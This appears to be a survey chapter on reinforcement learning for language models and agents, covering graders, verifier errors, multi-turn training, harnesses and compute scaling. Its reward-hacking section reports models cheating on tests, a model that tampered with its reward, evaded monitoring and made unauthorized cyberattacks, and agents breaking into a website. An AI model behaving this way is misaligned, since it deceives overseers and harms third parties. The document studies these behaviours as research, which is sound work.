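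Most work can't be checked with an answer key, tests or a formal language. For medical advice or a business report, developers can have a grading model score the answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. At one cent per grading, 5.3 million rollouts would cost $53,000, which a large developer can easily afford, so reliability is the bigger problem. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked grading models whether a response broke a rule, first giving them the rule alone and then as part of a longer set. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent to try melatonin on a 10-year-old for a few weeks, without suggesting they see a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked this as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but not when given the full set. Inconsistent graders were almost always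 more lenient with the full set, and inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Long rubrics probably have the same problem. Grading each item separately should avoid it, but a 30-item rubric would then need 30 calls instead of one.

Step-by-step rewards, also called process rewards, score the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grading model on about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH problems. When it chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grading model trained only on final answers. But the labels are expensive, and it is often unclear where one step ends or whether an odd-looking step is a useful detour. DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and abandoned them, partly because a model in training can learn to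 exploit the grader. On-policy distillation now provides similar feedback on each token without requiring anyone to label steps.

### Choosing problems by difficulty

A group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed teaches the model nothing, so developers want problems that the model solves some of the time. Rad and colleagues worked out how much this matters. With a perfect verifier, the speed at which GRPO raises the success rate s on a problem is proportional to

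$$[s(1-s)]^{3/2}$$

The formula gives 0.125 at a success rate of 50%, 0.027 at 10% and 0.001 at 1%, so learning is about five times slower at 10% than at 50%, and more than a hundred times slower at 1%. But the formula treats each problem in isolation. Practice on one problem can help with another, so a problem that is too hard at the start of a run may be worth adding later.

A developer can find suitable problems by having the starting model attempt each candidate several times and keeping those with middling success rates. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* when they chose 40 of the more than 100 types of puzzle in the ReasoningGym collection. They left out one type that their model already solved 80% of the time.

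A filter that discards problems the model fails in all eight trial attempts would remove about 66% of those with a true success rate of 5%. With 64 attempts, it would remove only 4% of them. Problems the model always fails are worth inspecting, because some have a wrong answer key. A middling success rate may mean that a problem is moderately hard, or that it is impossible to solve legitimately but has a loophole the model exploited in half its attempts.

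### Tasks that can be repeated

Developers train agents, models that act through tools over many steps, in simulated workplaces called environments, which contain tasks and a verifier to check the results. Companies now sell these environments. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that teaching a model to use banking websites involves simulating almost every step a customer might take. Chetan Rane, a product head at the data supplier Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures describe only Scale AI's own business, which includes selling environments.

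Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. A task is grindable if developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that resets to exactly the same state each time. Coding is grindable because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the software. Patel's example of a task that isn't grindable is computer use, where a model operates websites and applications as a person would. Checking whether an order went through is easy, yet models have improved more slowly at computer use than at coding. A thousand agents can't practice the same checkout on Amazon because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular sites, but this takes a lot of labor.

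Computer use is an imperfect test of the argument because, as Patel acknowledges, pretraining also provides less high-quality visual material, and video quickly reaches the limit on how much text and imagery a model can handle at once. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies of applications by itself.

The argument is stronger for running a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. People can learn from a few such experiences, but reinforcement learning needs vast numbers of attempts. Patel extends the argument to scientific theories in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because its motion should have made the stars appear to shift, and they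 saw no shift. Astronomers first measured it in 1838. A training run that rewarded theories for matching the available observations would have penalized the correct theory.

### Buying skills one at a time

If models need a purpose-built environment for every skill, progress depends on how many skills developers pay for. Patel made this objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were buying environments that taught models to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. In one example, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this, but Patel argued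 that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that training a new model for every such small task isn't worth the cost.

Patel considers the economic reply that even if a model could learn Excel on the job, teaching it once in training would save money over having it learn again for every customer. He accepts this for common tools but thinks that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. Developers would probably buy an Excel environment whether or not skills transferred well, so their purchases don't settle whether they do.

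The more ambitious reply is that training on enough different tasks produces general problem-solving. A model that has practised millions of tasks in thousands of environments may learn to plan, notice mistakes and keep going when instructions are vague, all of which are useful in any task. It could then learn a company's ways of working by reading about them on the job, with no further training. Patel describes this as the developers' central bet and calls the outcome an open empirical question. Patel offers only thin evidence against it, mainly a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. Rane told Kantrowitz that some generalization happens but has "fundamental limitations". Epoch AI found uneven gains across benchmarks, which also suggests that transfer is partial.

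### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Rad and colleagues asked whether such errors merely slow training down or can make the model worse. They found that the answer depends on a single quantity:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. If p is the share of the model's attempts that are wrong, η sets the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then p changes during training at the rate

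$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. When J is zero nothing systematic happens, and when J is negative wrong answers take over.

If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a perfect verifier makes the advantages of right and wrong attempts differ by 2.31 on average. If the tests instead accept 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, J, the first rate minus the second, is 0.6. The difference in advantages falls to 1.21, and the model still improves, but about half as fast. If the tests accepted 50% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones, J would be −0.1 and training would make the model worse.

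To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to write Python, and corrupted the rewards by different amounts. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. The theory also predicts that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy.

That prediction is too optimistic, because the errors of real tests are not random. The sorting program that always prints [1, 2, 3] passes every time. Early in training, perhaps 5% of wrong programs exploit a loophole like this. As the model learns to produce more of them, the false positive rate climbs towards 100%. If the tests accept 90% of correct programs, J ends up near −0.1, and training that at first favored correct solutions starts to make them rarer.

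A trainer can detect this by carefully checking a sample of rollouts by hand, calculating both rates, and repeating this during the run.

### Right answers without supporting reasoning

Rewarding only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to be sound, or even relevant. Yu and colleagues measured this in two ways. For the first, they cut the model's reasoning off after each token, made it answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the answer it had eventually given. The causal importance of the reasoning is

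$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where T is the length of the reasoning in tokens, p_k is the probability of that answer after k tokens, p_T is its probability after all of them, and JS is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. If the model already gives its answer a probability of 95% before reasoning and 97% afterwards, the score is close to zero. The second measure, sufficiency, is the share of cases in which another model, GPT-4o mini, reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question. The researchers first deleted the answer from the reasoning.

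Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 types of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's written reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On the others, it was 18 points less accurate. Training therefore improved accuracy in both cases, but on some puzzles the written reasoning contributed nothing to the improvement.

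These tests used small models and mostly short puzzles, and a long contest problem is much harder to solve without writing out the steps. The fault also seems fixable. On eight of the worst puzzles, fine-tuning on 64 worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 and improved accuracy. Adding either measure to the reward improved both measures without reducing accuracy. Trainers who want to check a model's work by its reasoning can run the same tests, cutting the reasoning short and asking a second model to recover the answer.

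### Gains from meaningless rewards

In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 500 problems from MATH.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
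| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards have a J of zero, but they still had an effect through clipping, which the formula above leaves out. Shao and colleagues found that clipping favors whatever the model already tends to do. This model often worked through problems by writing Python code without running it, which happened to help. It did so in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Meaningless rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers.

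Only about 8 of the 29 points clearly depended on rewarding correct answers. Many studies of reinforcement learning use Qwen models, and a gain reported only for Qwen is weak evidence that a new reward is good. Researchers can check by repeating the run with random rewards and with a model from another family.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, as the program that always prints [1, 2, 3] does. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a simpler test by the AI company Goodfire. Researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models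 learned to open it almost every time.

To test whether cheating in training spreads to other behavior, Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own environments that it knew to be hackable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that in simulated tests the resulting "Hacker-Opus" carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tasks unrelated to grading. For example, it would still refuse to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader clearly visible. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* likewise found that two open models,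 Kimi-K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, could learn to cheat often without becoming broadly harmful.

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a training reward that keeps rising while the score on hidden tests stalls or falls. Trainers can also plant "canaries", problems with an easy exploit, and check whether the model uses it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes testing how well canaries work. Reading the chain of thought catches some hacking but not all of it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that only 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Goodfire used a probe, a small model that detects concepts in another model's internal activity, and penalized the larger model when the probe detected cheating. This sharply reduced cheating, but so far only in models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. A more capable model might also learn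 to evade the probe.

### Models that try to please the grader

A model can exploit a weak test out of habit, without inferring how the grading works. In reward-seeking, the model infers what its grader will reward and acts accordingly, which may include behaving well. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts the same as an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to measure whether a model favors what graders reward or what its developer prefers. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while the developer prefers ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses list comprehensions in 80%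 of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the developer's preferences instead.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. The later version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. One test required it to promise not to use a restricted tool that it then needed to finish the task. To check the method, the researchers also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 result comes from a single run, but it is direct evidence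 that this kind of training can increase reward-seeking. Trainers can apply the same test to saved versions of their own models.

More diverse reinforcement learning might make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, according to *Physics of RL*, an analysis based on a toy mathematical model. If a run's million rollouts are spread evenly over 10 environments, the model gets 100,000 chances to learn the tricks of each one. With 10,000 environments, it gets only 100 chances at each, but working out what the grader wants is useful in all million rollouts. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

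The habits that developers want from wide training, such as planning and checking for mistakes, should spread for the same reason. A developer could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model with equal computation, one on a few environments and one on thousands, and comparing their grader gaps. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

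## Training agents to use tools over many steps

A model solving a mathematics problem writes one answer, and the verifier marks it. An agent repairing a large program needs many steps, because it first has to find out what the program contains. It searches the code, opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Each action and its result make up a turn, and one rollout can contain hundreds of turns. Researchers call training on such rollouts multi-turn or agentic reinforcement learning.

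The basic training cycle stays the same, but the context, all the text the model can use to choose its next action, now includes a lot that the model didn't generate. If a test run prints 2,000 tokens of error messages, training on those tokens would teach the model to produce error messages. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) excluded tool-result tokens from the update, so their models learned only from text they generated themselves.

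GRPO reinforces every action in a successful rollout, including the mistakes. This also matters more now, because a single reward at the end usually covers hundreds of actions. If an agent pursues a wrong theory for 40 of its 200 turns before it passes the tests, those 40 turns get as much credit as the rest.

A variant called GiGPO tries to fix this by looking for moments when several rollouts of the same task reached an identical state. It then compares what each did next:

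$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{E} + \omega A_{i,t}^{S}$$

Here A^E is the usual advantage of rollout i as a whole, A^S is the advantage of the rollout's action at turn t over other actions from the same state, and ω is the weight of A^S. If four rollouts pass through the same square of a maze, and only the two that turn left there reach the exit, turning left gets extra credit. The method works well in mazes but badly in programming, where two rollouts rarely contain exactly the same half-finished program.

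### Slow rollouts

Lambert reproduces a chart from Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, that covers a million rollouts from one day of a production training run. The medians were:

| Type of task | Time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 min | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 min | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 min | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 min | 1 |
| Web research | 51 min | 89 |
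| Web development | 58 min | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 min | 249 |

A turn in a software task took about 22 seconds on average, but the turns have to happen one after another, so more chips won't shorten a rollout much. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run used 650 successive batches of rollouts. Generating them would take about three days at 7 minutes a batch and six weeks at 93 minutes. The actual time would be longer, because a batch isn't complete until its slowest rollout ends.

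Developers can avoid the wait by generating rollouts continuously and updating the model on whichever have finished. But a long rollout may then come from a version of the model that is many updates old. Short rollouts also finish first, so without some correction the early updates would contain too many easy tasks.

Long tasks also require more memory. The model needs the whole history at each turn, so the software stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache to avoid processing the history again. If each of 249 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the history reaches 249,000 tokens, and reprocessing it from the start at every turn would mean handling about 31 million. The cache avoids this, but it grows with the history and takes up memory on the chips. Developers also need compute to monitor their agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026,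 the company estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, according to Lambert.

Training runs have grown to match. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 to keep improving the model over many thousands of updates. Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI* describes the company's training system, Rocket, as built for runs that last weeks or months on thousands of chips, where small numerical mismatches add up and hardware fails. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes a system that trains agents with 3 trillion parameters on a cluster of 10,000 chips, using contexts of up to a million tokens.

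### Small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It will complete a 249-step task 8% of the time, and to raise that to 50% it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. This compounding is one reason researchers report an agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

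Most mistakes aren't fatal, though. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps but notices and repairs half of them, it leaves an error on only 0.5% of steps and completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it repairs nine out of ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.5% or 0.1% would have the same effect, so we can't tell from the final success rate whether training taught the agent to make fewer mistakes or to repair more of them.

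Agents with similar average success rates can also differ in how consistently they succeed. Microsoft gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks in business settings such as retail, travel and banking. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with added reinforcement learning succeeded in 60.8% of attempts, compared with 51.7% for the ordinary version. The number of tasks it completed all 20 times nearly tripled, from 38 to 107. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a slightly lower average, 58.3%, but completed 231 tasks every time, so it would probably be the better choice for a company that wants to leave an agent unattended.

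### What multi-turn training improves

Zhu and colleagues tried to find out whether multi-turn training makes agents more careful or better at recovering. They trained two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on four main kinds of task:

- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice while avoiding holes, in up to 70 moves.
- In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and revises the program, up to 10 times.
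- In BFCL, it carries out requests by calling software tools, in up to 24 turns.
- In InterCode-SQL, it queries a database, in up to 10 turns.

The researchers mostly used GRPO, with 16 rollouts per task, and repeated much of the work with PPO and GiGPO. The prompt always included the number of turns the model had left.

To score the agents they used pass@(K,T), the chance that at least one of K rollouts succeeds within T turns:

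$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = \Pr\Big[\exists\, i \in \{1,\dots,K\} : R\big(\tau^{(i)}_{\le T}\big) = 1\Big]$$

where τ^(i) is the i-th rollout, cut off after T turns, and R is 1 for success. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task within 5 turns and a 30% chance within 10. Its pass@(8,5) is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and its pass@(8,10) is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

With the full number of turns, the trained models did better than the starting models at every K up to 128. (In single-answer tasks, some researchers have found that the starting model catches up when K is large.) With fewer turns, the advantage shrank or disappeared. The table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-4B as a percentage. The researchers' remedy, BudgetMix (last column), gives each training task a random turn limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum.

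| Task | Turns allowed | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| BFCL | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| InterCode-SQL | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

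Ordinary GRPO raised scores by 4 to 13 points when models had all the turns available, but brought no gain when they had only a quarter of them. On DeepCoder-MT, the larger model's score fell by 11 points at the tightest limit. Some FrozenLake maps are too big to cross in a quarter of the moves, which limits the score any model can reach. That can't explain the DeepCoder-MT result, because each turn there is a complete program and a perfect model would need only one.

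The researchers then compared the two models' individual actions. They collected situations from the middle of rollouts, half from the trained Qwen3-4B and half from the original, and sampled 16 next actions from each model in every situation. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored an action by the share of unit tests the new program passed. FrozenLake is simple enough that they could calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards.

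They repeated the comparison just after introducing an error. For FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. For DeepCoder-MT, they had a weaker model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model's next action was better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
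| Original model's final success after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's final success after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was no better at the average step, and if anything slightly worse, but it was clearly better at recovering from errors. Artificial errors may differ from the ones agents make themselves, and Zhu and colleagues treat them only as proxies. They also tested 191 real tool-call errors from BFCL rollouts. The trained model's next action fixed the error 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

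The trained model also did worse than the original early in a task but better late in it. This may be partly the same effect, since an agent still working on a program at turn 9 has usually already made mistakes.

Training can raise an agent's overall reward while making its individual actions worse, probably because a program that passes on the tenth submission gets the same reward as one that passes on the first. A sloppy first draft isn't penalized as long as the agent can fix it. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole rollouts rose by 0.331 during training while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. BudgetMix penalizes sloppy drafts because a rollout that runs out of turns gets no reward, and with it the quality of single actions no longer fell. Across both models and all three algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the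 turns, and did slightly better with the full number of turns.

Rewarding each step directly also helped in FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate the exact value of a move. They couldn't do this in BFCL, and even GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, couldn't grade the steps reliably enough to solve the problem.

An agent that relies on retrying after mistakes is a poor choice for making bank transfers or deleting records, where the first mistake may be permanent. A report that training improved an agent by 10 points should therefore include the number of turns the agent was allowed.

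### Unlikely rollouts made of ordinary steps

To explain how a model could complete more tasks without choosing better steps on average, Zhu and colleagues examined the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to each other's actions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they calculated the negative logarithm of the probability that the original model gave to each action, so higher values mean less likely actions. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the original's own. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so the trained model's individual actions were mostly ones the original might also have taken.

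For whole rollouts they added up the difference in log-probability between the two models over every turn, this time including the reasoning:

$$\text{LLR} = \sum_{t} \big[\log \pi_{RL}(r_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{B}(r_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

Here r_t is everything the model wrote at turn t, h_t is the history before it, π_RL is the trained model and π_B is the original. The total reached about 228 for successful rollouts by the trained model, which makes them roughly 10⁹⁹ times as probable under the trained model as under the original. It reached only 26 for successful rollouts by the original. Longer rollouts tend to have larger totals, but a difference of 186 remained when the researchers compared rollouts of similar length.

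Zhu and colleagues suggest that training teaches the model to combine ordinary actions into long sequences that the original model would almost never produce. This is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Any model will, on average, give its own writing a higher probability than another model does, and over thousands of tokens small differences in wording multiply into enormous ratios. The original model might also solve the same task with a different sequence. The recovery experiments are more convincing because they measure success directly.

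These results all come from small models. The researchers found similar effects of turn limits in two 8-billion-parameter models from other families, but they tested no model close to frontier size. Their longest tasks allowed 70 turns, while Microsoft AI's median software rollout had 249. A larger model trained on more varied tasks might also improve at single steps.

### The software around the model

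A language model on its own only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the program that writes each prompt, runs the tools the model calls, returns the results, and repeats this until the task is finished.

On long tasks, the harness also has to manage the context. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model can read 200,000 at once, the agent runs out of room at turn 200. The harness can then have the model summarize its work and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. A 5,000-token summary frees nearly all the space, but it may omit that one attempted repair broke something else, and the agent may then try that repair again.

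Notes saved in a file are a simple form of memory that survives compaction, if the agent writes down the right things and looks them up later. Van Duijn and colleagues also count longer or compressed contexts and further fine-tuning as memory. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the agent doesn't need to look anything up, but it is too slow to do every few turns.

Some harnesses run several agents at once. A lead agent can give parts of a job to subagents, each of which starts with an empty context and sends back a short report. If a subagent searches 50 files, the lead agent can read the report instead of the files. Several agents can also work as equals and send each other messages. Both arrangements work best when the job splits into independent parts, because two agents editing the same file can undo each other's changes.

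Developers can include the harness in training, so that the model is trained with the tools and summaries it will have when deployed. MiniMax built the first version of its Forge system to train models inside complete agents, including "black-box" agents.

### How much the harness adds

For a strong model, an elaborate harness may add very little. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested this on MLE-bench, which ranks machine learning systems built by agents against human entries. They fixed the hardware and time limits and mostly used one open model, GLM 5.2, so that differences in results came from the harness.

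Access to a computer made by far the largest difference. In one setup, the model received a description of the data and had to write a complete program in a single reply, with error messages sent back if the program crashed. In the other, it could open files, run code and debug as it went. Two strong models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, improved dramatically with this access, and weaker models improved too. A basic harness that lets a model act and see the results therefore matters a great deal.

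The researchers next tried four strategies for choosing which earlier solution to build on, such as always improving the best one so far or starting over every time. The largest difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +6.6, so it could easily be due to chance. A single agent working for 24 hours with no imposed search strategy won medals significantly more often than any of the four.

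Adding more agents didn't significantly help either. The percentile in this table is the share of human entries that the agent beat, averaged over 14 tasks:

| Setup | Percentile | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 55.7% |
| One agent with subagents | 63.6 | 45.2% |
| Three agents in parallel | 67.8 | 52.4% |
| Three agents in parallel, exchanging messages | 58.9 | 33.3% |

The agents that exchanged messages produced a medal-winning solution for 53% of tasks, which means much of their poor result came from submitting the wrong solution. The three agents also had to share one machine that had a single graphics chip. The experiment provides little evidence about large teams whose agents each have their own hardware, or about jobs that are easier to divide than building one model.

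Brilliantov and colleagues also compared their single agent with four published harnesses designed for this work. The agent matched or beat the harnesses with every frontier model they tried. With the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses scored higher on average, though the confidence intervals for medal rates overlapped. The researchers suggest that post-training models as coding agents now gives them many of the capabilities engineers used to build into harnesses by hand. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because Gemma also differs from the frontier models in size and pretraining, not only in how much it was trained to use tools.

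## Deciding how much compute to spend on reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed number of chips can use them to pretrain a better base model, run more reinforcement learning, or run the finished model for longer on each query. Pretraining loss falls so regularly as compute increases that developers can forecast the results of a large run from small ones. They had no comparable way to forecast reinforcement learning until 2025, when Khatri and colleagues published a formula for it and a training recipe called ScaleRL.

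### The ScaleRL curve

The formula gives the share of problems R that a model solves after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

- R₀ is the share the model solves at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the share it would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain.
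- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose the starting score R₀ is 0.40, the ceiling A is 0.60, the exponent B is 1 and the midpoint C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 hours the model scores 0.40 + 0.20/11, or 0.418. It scores 0.50 after 10,000 hours and 0.58 after 90,000. Another ninefold increase, to 810,000 hours, would add less than 0.02. If B were 2, the model would reach 0.58 after only 30,000 hours, but the ceiling would still be 0.60. A developer whose model scores 0.58 should therefore look for a way to raise the ceiling.

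To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise unusually fast. Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the score leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but didn't change the first curve's ceiling.

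The curve also helps developers choose between recipes. A second recipe might have a ceiling of 0.70 and a C_mid of 30,000 hours, with the same R₀ and B as before. At 5,000 hours it would score 0.443, against 0.467 for the first recipe. The two would score the same at 30,000 hours, and at 50,000 the second would score 0.588 against 0.567. A developer who picked the recipe with the higher score in a short test would choose the worse one for a run longer than 30,000 hours.

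### What raises the ceiling

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on experiments that changed one part of the training at a time. Some changes raised the level at which the model's performance plateaued, while others only helped it approach that level faster.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Beat the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the compute |
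| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| CISPO or GSPO update rule instead of DAPO's | Much higher | CISPO also more efficient |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
| Generating rollouts continuously while training | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | About the same | About the same |
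| 8 to 32 rollouts per problem, with the same total | About the same | About the same |

These effects don't simply add up. The researchers found most of them by improving a weak starting recipe. When they removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most versions reached a similar performance ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency.

The ceiling also applies only to problems like those in training. With small updates, the model kept improving on the 1,000 reserved problems after its scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. A developer deciding when to stop training should track both sets of scores.

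### When a run never levels off

If a run ends while scores are still climbing steadily, very different ceilings can fit the data about equally well. The middle of the curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so researchers can fit a line instead:

$$R(C) \approx R_{ref} + b\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{ref})$$

Here C_ref is any convenient amount of compute, R_ref is the score at that amount, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase.

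For the model with a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 10,000 hours, b is about 0.115 near the midpoint. At 20,000 hours, the line predicts 0.535 and the full curve predicts 0.533. At a million hours, the line predicts 0.73, which is above the model's ceiling. The approximation works within the range of the data and a little beyond it, but it can't predict a plateau.

### Dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

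Each ScaleRL curve describes one base model, so it doesn't show whether longer pretraining would have been a better use of the compute. Testing this with full-size language models would mean repeating both pretraining and reinforcement learning dozens of times. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead, because small models can learn it and a program can check every move.

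They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to "reason" by writing out several possible continuations, entirely in chess moves, before choosing one. The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. For this stage they used four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters, each at several points in its pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

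Pretraining loss closely predicted how well models performed after reinforcement learning. At a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower loss solved more puzzles on the first attempt. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Loss was less closely related to the models' scores before reinforcement learning.

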